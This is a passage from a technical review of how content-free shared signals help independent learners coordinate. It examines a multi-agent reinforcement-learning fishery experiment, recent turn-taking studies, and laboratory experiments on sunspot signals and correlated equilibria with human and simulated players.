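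All these results depend on the learning algorithm. Danassis and colleagues also tried DDPG, the single-agent method that MADDPG builds on, but it never found a sustainable policy, with or without the signal. They suspect that PPO succeeds because it avoids large policy changes, which can wipe out the fish.

### Taking turns

Danassis and colleagues show how a convention developed in one run with four agents, four signal values and M = 0.5. Agents 1 and 3 came to fish on the first and third values, and agents 2 and 4 on the second and fourth, so the agents used the four-step cycle as if it had two steps. In a sustainable run without the signal, all four agents fished at every step, with an average effort of about 40%.

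At the junction, cars had to take turns because they would crash if both went. In the fishery, taking turns does not in itself improve the catch, because the stock and the total catch depend only on the total effort. Four agents that each fish at 40% have a total effort of 1.6, and so do two agents that fish at 80% while the other two rest. Both groups leave the same number of fish in the water and eventually catch about 0.48 per step.

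In another run, two agents had three signal values. They took turns fishing on the first two and both rested on the third. Resting helps if the agents fish at full effort, because at M = 0.5 one agent fishing at full effort at every step slowly exhausts the stock. With a rest every third step, the stock recovers, and the pair would catch about 117 over 500 steps. If both agents instead fished steadily at 34% effort, they would catch about 131. In practice, pairs without a signal earned 122 at this level of abundance, and those with a two-value signal earned 112.

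Stronger evidence of turn-taking comes from counting how many agents are idle (effort below 0.33), moderate or active (0.66 or above). Danassis and colleagues compare groups at the lowest abundance at which each kind of group survives, which means that the groups with a signal face scarcer fish. Their appendix also allows a comparison at equal abundance. With eight agents and M = 0.6, the averages are:

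| | Idle | Moderate | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0.0 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Signal | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.9 |

The eight agents earned nearly equal amounts (Jain index 0.992), so the idle agents cannot have been the same ones throughout. The index was above 0.97 in all settings, with and without the signal. The agents in the fishery shared fairly even without a signal, whereas agents following the back-off rule for radio channels needed many signal values to do so.

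### What steady fishing could achieve

Danassis and colleagues state a theorem that a single owner with full information should always switch between fishing at maximum effort and not fishing. They note that the two agents' rest period resembles this strategy. If the theorem were right, a clock would help even an owner with no one to coordinate with.

The theorem cannot be right in general. At M = 0.5, four agents at full effort remove all the fish in one step, so an owner restricted to full effort or none could fish only once and would earn about 1.6 in total. A steady effort below the maximum can earn over 160 times as much.

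The best steady effort can be derived from the total catch, which equals the initial stock plus all later growth, minus whatever is left at the end. Growth over one step is w · exp(1 − w/S) − w, which is largest when w is about 0.43S. The owner should therefore leave this amount in the water after every step except the last, when there is no reason to leave any. This takes a constant effort after the first step and yields about 0.33S per step. The published proof uses the sign of a coefficient to choose between full effort and none, but this coefficient is zero along the best path, so its sign cannot determine the best effort there.

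The table compares the earnings in the experiments with the most that the agents could have earned together:

| Agents | M | No signal | Signal | Best possible (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 122 | 112 | 131 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 179 | 187 | 262 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 5 | 160 | 420 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 196 | 203 | 1,470 |
| 32 | 0.7 | 34 | 197 | 2,940 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 297 | 5,351 | 8,400 |

Every group could have come close to the figures in the last column without a signal, by fishing steadily at the right effort. In the small model of the matching game, agents had a reason to use the signal only if they lost something by always doing the same thing. In the fishery, they lose nothing by always fishing at the same effort, provided that it is moderate. Since the best policy was already available without the signal, the signal must have helped by changing what the agents learned, although Danassis and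 colleagues attribute its benefit partly to a larger set of joint policies.

Self-interest explains part of the shortfall. If each of four agents at M = 0.5 chose the steady effort that earned it the most, given the others' efforts, each would fish at about 43%. This is close to the 40% that Danassis and colleagues observed without the signal, and above the 34% that would be best for the group. With more agents, each bears a smaller share of the damage it does, so it has a stronger incentive to overfish.

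### Restraint or unfinished learning?

Turn-taking explains the signal's effect less easily in large groups. With 64 agents at M = 1.1, all the agents in the control fished at close to full effort and earned 5,225 in total. With the signal, about 56 agents were active at any time, six were moderate and one or two were idle. This small reduction in effort raised total earnings by 59%.

Any one of these agents would earn more by departing from the pattern alone and fishing at full effort, unless the others punished it, so the pattern is probably not a convention in the sense used here. The agents may not have finished learning to be selfish. Training stopped after about 1,200 of the 5,000 possible episodes, as soon as total rewards were steady enough.

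Unfinished learning could also help to explain why larger signals worked better. Danassis and colleagues varied the number of signal values for 32 agents and measured total earnings:

| Signal values | M = 0.7 | M = 0.8 | M = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no signal) | 34 | 87 | 166 |
| 16 | 185 | 250 | 431 |
| 23 | 159 | 261 | 497 |
| 32 | 197 | 316 | 637 |
| 41 | 219 | 377 | 785 |
| 48 | 221 | 423 | 970 |

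The number of signal values does not have to match the number of agents or divide evenly into it, so the method is easier to use when the number of agents is unknown. Danassis and colleagues suggest that more values allow more joint strategies, including rest periods. But with more values, each one comes up less often, so agents have fewer chances to learn that they could fish harder when it appears. In these runs, training converged 22% to 41% sooner with a signal than without. Training every group for the full 5,000 episodes would show whether the extra earnings last.

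### How strongly agents respond to the signal

To measure the signal's influence, Danassis and colleagues adapt the *causal influence of communication*, a measure that other researchers developed for messages between agents. It estimates the mutual information between the signal and one agent's effort, as follows:

1. Divide the range of possible efforts into intervals.
2. Pick a random previous effort and revenue for the agent.
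3. Combine these with each signal value in turn, and sample 100 actions from the agent's policy for each value.
4. Calculate the mutual information between the signal value and the interval in which the action falls.
5. Repeat this for 100 random combinations of effort and revenue, and average the results.

The procedure changes the signal and holds the other inputs fixed, so it measures the signal's causal effect on the agent's choice. But the random inputs may include situations that the agent never meets in the fishery.

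Chance differences between samples make the estimate slightly positive even when an agent's policy ignores the signal. With G signal values and B intervals, this error is about (G − 1)(B − 1)/(200G). For eleven intervals, it would be 0.038 with four signal values and 0.049 with 64. The reported values at M = 0.2, where the fish always ran out within a few steps, are 0.037 and 0.048, so these agents had probably learned nothing about the signal.

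In the smaller groups that kept the fish alive, the signal's influence was generally higher when fish were scarce. With eight agents, it fell from 1.01 at M = 0.4 to 0.43 at M = 0.9 and 0.10 at M = 1.2. Danassis and colleagues conclude that agents rely more on the signal when coordination is harder. The pattern does not hold for the largest group, of 64 agents, where influence was 0.14 at M = 0.5 and about 0.3 from M = 1.0 upwards.

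High influence does not necessarily come with a large benefit:

| Agents | M | Influence | Change in earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.91 | +4% (p = 0.43) |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.74 | +37% |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.01 | +3,306% |
| 64 | 1.0 | 0.33 | +1,700% |

The first row shows the setting from the turn-taking example. Influence was higher there than in any other setting with four agents, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the calculation that turn-taking and steady fishing can produce the same catch.

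The measure also covers only one agent at a time, so a high value does not show good coordination. All four agents could fish on the same two signal values and wipe out the fish. A measure of coordination would have to compare the agents' responses, for instance by testing whether total effort varies less than it would if they acted independently.

### A clock or a common signal?

A repeating signal works as a clock, so a single agent can use it to follow a schedule such as fishing for two steps and resting for one. All agents also observe the same signal, so they can use it to coordinate their schedules. The constant signal in the control serves neither purpose, so comparing the two conditions cannot show whether timing or coordination matters.

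No run in the main paper or its appendices used unsynchronised signals. The signal starts at a random value in each episode, but that value is the same for all agents.

Separating the two effects would take further versions of the experiment:

| | Same value for all agents | Separate values for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeats in a fixed order** | Tested: clock and common signal | Not tested: clock only |
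| **Random at every step** | Not tested: common signal only | Not tested: extra inputs only |

For the clock-only version, the agents' starting values would have to be drawn separately in every episode. If the offset between their signals were fixed, for example with agent 2's always one step ahead of agent 1's, the agents could still learn the same turns under different labels. The version with separate random values would test whether extra inputs and weights alone improve learning.

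The fishery gives a reason to expect that a common signal matters to agents that take turns. Suppose four agents at M = 0.5 each fish at 80% effort on every second step. If two fish on odd steps and two on even steps, they catch about 239 in an episode. If each agent has a private clock with a random start, the outcome varies:

- In three episodes out of eight, the agents split two and two, and catch the same 239.
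- In four out of eight, they split three and one, and catch about 151.
- In one out of eight, all four fish at the same time and remove every fish on their first turn.

The average is about 165, so these agents would lose almost a third of their catch. But they could avoid the loss by ignoring their clocks and fishing steadily at 40%. If agents trained with private clocks did as well as agents with a common signal, the published gains would not be evidence of coordination through that signal.

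Agents in the control can also keep time, because each sees its own previous effort. An agent can alternate by resting after it fishes and fishing after it rests. If two pairs happened to start on opposite steps, they could reproduce the four-agent convention without any signal. Longer schedules are harder, because an agent that has rested twice sees the same inputs as one that has rested once.

### Work since 2021

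There is no known replication of the fishery experiment, and no known study from 2025 or 2026 gives separately learning agents a common signal without content. Several recent papers study parts of the problem.

*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tests whether self-interested agents learn to take turns without an outside signal. In the game, bear cubs share a jar of honey. A cub that reaches the jar alone gets the full reward. If several but not all of the cubs arrive together, each gets a small fixed share. If all of them arrive together, none gets anything. The group does best with strict rotation, in which each cub takes one turn per cycle.

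The agents use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. Papadopoulos and colleagues scored them on six measures of turn-taking, and the learners did worse on all six than agents that acted at random. On the measure that showed the contrast most sharply, agents without a memory of earlier episodes scored 20% below random play with two agents and 92% below it with ten. Agents with such a memory scored 76% below random play with five agents and 10% below it with ten.

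At the same time, conventional measures of fairness often exceeded 0.9. Rewards can even out over many episodes without regular rotation, so the high Jain index in the fishery does not show turn-taking either. It only rules out fixed roles. The case for turn-taking also depends on the example run and the agents' measured response to the signal. A repeating signal with one value per cub would make strict rotation easy to represent, but Papadopoulos and colleagues' results do not show whether Q-learners would learn it.

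*Prediction-Aware Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives a theoretical result that comes closer to separate learners with a common signal. Its agents adjust their behaviour using predictions about their changing environment. If they all use the same prediction model, their policies become implicitly coordinated because they depend on the same signal, even though each agent learns separately. One of the paper's performance guarantees then no longer requires the number of rounds to be large compared with the square of the number of agents. But a prediction is useful in itself, so this signal has content, and the result does not show that agents would learn to coordinate using an arbitrary number.

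*Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* uses a signal without content, which all agents reconstruct from a public seed during play. But a central teacher supplies the convention, so the agents do not have to discover one themselves.

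## Laboratory experiments with people and simulated players

The fishery experiment used one kind of signal, so it cannot show which features of a signal make players respond to it. Economists have varied such features in experiments where a group of people plays the same game for dozens of rounds while screens show random announcements. The experimenters change the wording of the announcements, who sees them, or what the players can earn.

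Unlike untrained networks, the participants can read. A forecast of high employment suggests to them what to do before anyone has earned anything, and everyone knows that the others have read it too. Some of the results depend on this shared understanding, while others follow from the payoffs and should hold for most kinds of learner.

### Words and symbols

John Duffy, Ernest Lai and Wooyoung Lim compared words with empty symbols directly, and Arifovic, Boitnott and Duffy, in *Learning Correlated Equilibria*, report their data. Two players each choose C or D. If both choose C, the first player earns 9 and the second 3. If both choose D, the first earns 3 and the second 9. If they choose differently, both get nothing. In each of 60 rounds, some pairs saw a random recommendation of C or D, the same for both players. Other pairs saw @ or #, and the rest saw nothing. This is how often pairs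 chose the same action in the last ten rounds:

| Signal | New partner each round | Same partner throughout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% |
| @ or # | 67% | 100% |
| C or D | 99% | 88% |

With changing partners, the words removed almost all coordination failures, while the symbols raised the coordination rate by only 8 percentage points, less than half a standard deviation across groups. Fixed pairs who saw the symbols eventually coordinated every time. They may have taken turns instead of following the symbols, but Arifovic, Boitnott and Duffy note that the symbols seem to have influenced which action people chose, especially in fixed pairs. So people can probably give an empty signal a meaning, and more easily with one partner than in a changing group. Agents that always train together are in the same position as the fixed pairs.

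An earlier experiment also suggests that wording matters. In *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Duffy and Fisher (2005) created a market in which either a high or a low price could sustain itself. Some traders did better at the high price and others at the low. Random announcements forecast one price or the other, and the traders had learned in a training phase to connect each forecast with the matching price. Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2012) report in an early version of *The Power of Sunspots* that forecasts of "sunshine" or "rain" had no effect on traders without such training. By their account, the wording and the training changed together, so it is hard to tell which made the difference.

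Training can give a signal meaning without any words. In a 1993 experiment by Marimon, Spear and Sunder, which Fehr and colleagues also describe, a square on the screen blinked red in odd rounds and yellow in even ones. For the first 16 to 20 rounds, the number of players in the market changed with the colour, which made prices rise and fall. The experimenters then held the number of players constant. In four out of five sessions, people kept forecasting alternating prices, although actual prices differed widely from the predicted cycle. Because the signal repeated regularly, they may have continued an old habit without looking at the square. Agents in the fishery could likewise have used their signal as a private clock.

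A designer could try the same procedure with neural networks by letting the signal affect rewards early in training and then removing the effect. The networks would start the second stage already responding differently to different signal values, whereas agents in the small model of the matching game did so only by luck.

Other experiments have used no training. In *The Power of Sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) had pairs of people choose whole numbers from 0 to 100. If the players chose a and b, each earned 200 − (a − b)²/50 points. Both earned the maximum of 200 points if they chose the same number, whichever number it was. The safest choice was 50, because it guaranteed at least 150 points whatever the partner did. Groups of six played 80 rounds, with new pairs each round.

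All six groups that had no signal settled on 50. Six other groups saw a public signal, either 0 or 100, and all six came to choose the number shown. Nobody had told them to follow it, and the instructions made clear that it did not affect their earnings. But they hardly had to learn this rule, since in the first ten rounds their choices were already about 43 away from 50 on average, where the maximum distance was 50. The signal had an obvious meaning from the start because it was one of the numbers they could choose.

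These groups earned less than groups without a signal (an average of 195 points per round, compared with 199), mainly because they took slightly longer to agree.

### Who has to see the signal

In other versions of the game, the players saw different signals. A computer drew 0 or 100, and each player received a private copy that was correct 75% or 95% of the time. Partners therefore saw the same number in 62.5% or 90.5% of rounds. In a further version, both players received the same correct number, but each had a 10% chance of receiving nothing. Fehr and colleagues count a group as settled if at least four of its six players used nearly the same strategy towards the end:

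| What players saw | Groups | Followed a signal | Settled on 50 | Did not settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private signals, 62.5% alike | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Private signals, 90.5% alike | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| One signal, each player misses 10% | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| One public signal | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Two public signals | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| One public and one private signal | 12 | 7 | 1 | 4 |

In theory, players should ignore private signals in this game. If your partner moves a distance d from 50 towards their own signal, your best reply is to move c · d towards yours, where c is the probability that the two signals agree minus the probability that they differ. With the less accurate signals, c is 0.25. If your partner always chooses the number they see, d is 50 and you should move only 12.5. Your partner should then move about 3, and soon you both choose 50. With the more accurate signals, c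 is 0.81 and the distance shrinks much more slowly, from 50 to 40.5 and then to 32.8. With a public signal, c is 1, so neither of you has a reason to move back towards 50.

The two groups that followed the more accurate private signals chose roughly 10 and 90, about one step from 0 and 100. They had little reason to go further, because if both players choose the number they see, each expects 181 points, and the best reply raises that to only 183. With the less accurate signals, the best reply raises the expected payoff from 125 to 153, and all six groups learned to ignore the signals.

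This result should carry over to trained agents, because it depends on the payoffs and not on how people interpret the numbers. If two agents adjust d by gradient steps, their response to private signals fades at a rate proportional to 1 − c. It would fade about a quarter as fast with the more accurate signals as with the less accurate ones. Random rewards would make the small advantage of ignoring the signals even harder to detect. Networks whose copies of a signal occasionally differ could therefore keep responding to it for a long time, even though they would do better to stop.

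Adding a private signal to a public one made coordination harder. Of the 12 groups that saw both, five chose the public number and two chose 25 when it was 0 and 75 when it was 100. (The text of the paper gives three groups for this compromise, but its totals fit two.) Four groups never settled. Partners' choices matched, to within one, in 55% of rounds, compared with 83% when there was only a public signal. All six groups with two public signals learned to choose their average, so having two signals was not itself the problem. Players struggled because they had to learn to ignore one meaningless number while responding to another. Trained agents might face the same difficulty if some of their inputs are private noise, but they wouldn't necessarily find the compromise of 25 and 75. Fehr and colleagues explain that compromise as a cautious response to the mixture of strategies people brought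 with them. In the first round, 43% of players followed the public signal and 32% chose 50.

### When a fixed action pays more

The equilibria in the number game all paid the same. Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2018), in *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, used a game with unequal payoffs to test whether people would follow a signal that cost them money. Six players each ran a firm and forecast the average employment of the other five. A program then hired the number of workers that would be most profitable if the forecast was right. Firms were more productive when the others employed more people, so forecasts could be self-fulfilling. If everyone forecast 13 or more workers, each firm hired 16 and earned 8 per round. If everyone forecast 11.5 or fewer, each hired 6.25 and earned 3.125.

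Before each round, a random announcement predicted high or low employment. A high forecast was followed by another high one 80% of the time, and a low forecast by another low one 70% of the time. In the long run, 60% of forecasts would be high, so firms that always followed the forecasts would average about 6.05 per round, compared with 8 if they always hired 16.

The players nevertheless followed the announcements in most sessions. When their pay depended on profits, four of the six groups followed them, with some lapses. Of the other two, one drifted towards high employment and one towards low, whatever the announcement. When pay depended on the accuracy of forecasts, so that neither level of employment was better, five of six groups followed the announcements and one settled on low employment.

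A difference of one group is too small to show that the payoffs mattered. But players followed the forecasts more closely when only accuracy counted. After a high forecast, 84% of hiring decisions were close to 16, compared with 76% when players earned profits. After a low forecast, 98% were close to 6.25, compared with 89%.

High employment was also harder to reach, because hiring 16 workers paid more than hiring 6.25 only if at least five of the six firms did it. In the profit session that drifted towards low employment, only two or three players chose high during a run of ten high forecasts. They lost money and gave up. In another session, two or three players chose high in one run of high forecasts. In the next run, the number rose to four, then five, then all six, and the group followed the announcements from then on.

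Arifovic and Jiang (2014), in *Do Sunspots Matter? Evidence from an Experimental Study of Bank Runs*, varied how hard it was to coordinate on the better outcome. Ten depositors each decided whether to withdraw or wait. Waiting paid more than withdrawing only if enough others also waited, and everyone did better if all waited than if all withdrew. A random announcement forecast that many or few people would withdraw. Each session lasted 50 rounds, after six practice rounds.

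| Share that must wait for waiting to pay | Followed the announcement | Always waited | Always withdrew | Extra withdrawals after a forecast of many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 of 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 4 of 6 | 0 | 2 | 5.09 |
| 90% | 0 of 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.69 |

A few players in these groups still deviated, so "always" describes the group as a whole. The two groups in the middle row that always withdrew had first followed the announcement, one for about 20 rounds and the other for about 26. But when it forecast few withdrawals, too many people still took their money out. Those who had trusted the forecast lost out, and the announcement stopped having an effect.

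All 18 sessions had the same practice rounds, in which the experimenters set the number of withdrawals so that every announcement came true. Practice and clear wording were therefore not enough to make people follow a signal when one action was an obvious choice. Arifovic and Jiang had picked the 70% level because groups facing similar requirements in an earlier experiment without announcements had reached widely different outcomes.

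A game by Beugnot and colleagues fits this pattern. As Fehr and colleagues summarise it, three players saw a random announcement of "work" or "strike". "Work" was the better-paid and safer choice. The players did not learn to follow the announcement, and moved somewhat towards always working.

People are also selective about recommendations that only they can see. John Duffy and Nick Feltovich tested this in a game of Chicken, which Arifovic, Boitnott and Duffy also describe. Two players who both yield earn 7 each. If only one yields, that player earns 3 and the other 9, and if neither does, both earn nothing. A player in the mixed equilibrium expects 5.4. The experimenters drew private recommendations from four distributions:

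| Both yield | Exactly one yields | Neither yields | Payoff if both obey | Is obeying an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 6.33 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.8 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 6.8 | No |

Fehr and colleagues report that people responded to recommendations that improved on the Nash equilibria, but learned to ignore bad recommendations and those that were not an equilibrium. With the distribution in the last row, a player told to yield has an expected payoff of 6.6 from obeying and 8 from going, so the player gains by disobeying. With the distribution in the third row, a player gains nothing by disobeying if the other player obeys, yet people still learned to ignore it. In a related experiment by Cason and Sharma, about 80% of people followed recommendations that would raise their average payoff. Some of the rest seem to have doubted that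 their partners would follow.

Self-interested learning agents should also abandon recommendations when disobeying earns them more reward. It is less clear that they would abandon a bad equilibrium, because agents that had already learned to obey would gain nothing by changing alone. People, by contrast, could judge the recommendations as a whole and decide not to start following them.

### Watching others

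More information about the other players can make a signal less influential. Duffy and Fisher compared call markets with double auctions. In a call market, traders submit sealed bids and offers, and all trades take place together at one price. In a double auction, traders see one another's bids and offers as they arrive and can trade at any time. The price forecasts affected behaviour in every call market but in only four of nine double auctions. Duffy and Fisher attribute this to the faster flow of information in the double auctions.

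Battiston and Harrison (2023) studied information about others more directly in *Believe it or Not*. At the start of each round, an experimenter drew a red or a blue ball in front of everyone, and all the screens turned that colour. Groups of four then chose between a red and a blue asset. Each player earned $5 for every other member who chose the same asset, plus a private bonus of $0 to $5 that depended on which asset they chose. The two bonuses added up to $5 and changed randomly every round.

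On average, each player would earn $11.50 if everyone chose the asset with the higher bonus, and $17.50 if everyone followed the screen. They would also earn $17.50 if everyone always chose red, so they did not need the signal to earn that much. But a player with a $5 bonus for the other colour should follow the screen only if they expect more than two thirds of the others to do so.

At first, the screen had no effect. People chose the asset that matched its colour half the time, even though the assets had the same names as the colours. By the last rounds, they chose it more than 90% of the time. In the final 20 of the 80 rounds, 26 of the 30 groups followed the screen more than 76% of the time. No group chose either colour more than 76% of the time, so none had settled on a fixed asset.

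Agents in the small model of the matching game settled on a fixed action about half the time. One likely reason the laboratory groups behaved differently is that most of them received a hint. After every 20 rounds, they saw what they would have earned if everyone had always followed the signal on the screen, but not what they would have earned by always choosing red. Use of the signal jumped after the first hint, and Battiston and Harrison find that groups coordinated on the signal more when they received the hint.

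Information about other players' past choices instead made people less likely to follow the screen, particularly early on. Depending on the version, people saw the last choice of one or more members of their group, or the number who had chosen red. Battiston and Harrison had expected this information to speed up coordination, but a past choice of red is a poor clue to a player's rule, because that player may have been following the screen or may have had a high bonus for red.

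Trained agents that observe one another's actions could run into the same problem, because they have more inputs to respond to and those actions are mostly noise early in training. The effect of the hint is harder to transfer to trained agents. A centralised training program could calculate what the team would earn under a given convention and steer the agents towards that convention, but agents that learn separately never receive that figure and could not interpret it.

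### Simulated players

To study learning without language, Arifovic, Boitnott and Duffy ran their game with simulated players. Each player holds 180 candidate strategies. A strategy consists of a probability of following the recommendation, together with one action for odd rounds and one for even rounds, which the player uses when it doesn't follow. The strategies are random at the start. Every two rounds, a player updates them as follows:

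1. It makes small random changes to a few of the strategies.
2. It calculates what each strategy would have earned against the other player's last two actions.
3. It draws two strategies at random and keeps a copy of the better one, and repeats this 180 times to form a new set.
4. It picks one strategy from the set to play, with a probability proportional to what the strategy would have earned.

For the symbols, each strategy also contains the probability that @ means C and # means D, as opposed to the reverse. This starts out random too, so the players have to learn both what a symbol means and whether to follow it. For the words, the meaning is part of the program. These are averages over 500 simulations for each setting:

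| Signal | Same action, changing partners | Same action, fixed partners | Probability of following, changing partners | Probability of following, fixed partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% | – | – |
| @ or # | 74% | 93% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| C or D | 98% | 96% | 0.97 | 0.84 |

The first two columns of figures cover the last ten rounds, and the other two cover the last 15. The simulated players learned to follow the words and ignore the symbols. They coordinated less often with symbols than with no signal. A player that follows a symbol before the players have agreed on its meaning acts almost at random, which makes it harder for the others to learn anything about it.

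Arifovic, Boitnott and Duffy conclude that the simulations fit human behaviour well, which is fair for signals that were words but less so in the other conditions. With changing partners and no signal, people chose the same action only 60% of the time at the end, compared with 98% for the simulated players. With fixed partners, the simulations clearly underestimate how much people followed the symbols.

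The simulated players did use one signal without content, the round number. Because a strategy can contain different actions for odd and even rounds, two players can take turns without any recommendation. In the simulations with fixed partners and no other signal, about 51% of players ended up alternating and the other 49% always took the same action. The round number had an advantage over the symbols because every strategy specified an action for odd rounds and an action for even rounds, whereas players could choose to ignore the symbols and would then have to learn to attend to them again.

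### Starting without a vocabulary

Similar calculations show what might have happened in the human experiments if the players had started without knowing what the announcements suggested. Suppose two agents in the number game see a public signal and adjust their choices by gradient steps. Each moves towards the other's choice, so the gap closes, but the sum of their choices stays the same. If they start at 52 and 50 when the signal is 100, they both end at 51. A slight initial response to the signal stays the same size, whereas in the matching game it grew until the agents always chose one side. The six human groups that chose 0 and 100 could do so because they had started close to those numbers.

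In the employment game, whether learners follow the signal depends on their initial forecasts. Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna describe a learner that keeps a separate forecast for each announcement and moves it towards the employment it observes. A forecast above about 12.5 tends to rise to 16, and one below tends to fall to 6.25. A group of such learners comes to follow the announcements only if its forecasts for the two announcements start on opposite sides of 12.5. The practice rounds ensured this by showing players employment of about 15 after high forecasts and about 7 after low ones. An untrained network would probably make similar forecasts for both announcements, and would then learn to hire the same number of workers every time.

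The same problem arises in the bank-run game at the 70% level. If half the depositors wait, withdrawing pays more regardless of the announcement. Learners that began by choosing at random would therefore tend to settle on always withdrawing, as all the human groups did at the 90% level. The four groups that followed the announcement could do so because practice and wording had given them different expectations for each forecast.

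The employment and bank-run experiments are mainly evidence that a convention can last once people have one, in some cases even when a fixed action would pay them more. The groups with coloured screens come closer to forming a convention from nothing, because they began by ignoring the colour, but their assets were named after the colours and most of the groups had the hint. The pairs who saw @ and # are the closest human parallel to how a signal acquires meaning among new learners.

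Agents built on language models would start somewhere between people and untrained networks. They have learned from human text what "high" or "100" suggests, so they might follow such an announcement immediately. A test of whether they can give meaning to an empty signal would therefore have to use arbitrary symbols. It would also have to shuffle the order in which each agent reads about the symbols and the actions, so that copies of one model could not agree through a shared bias.
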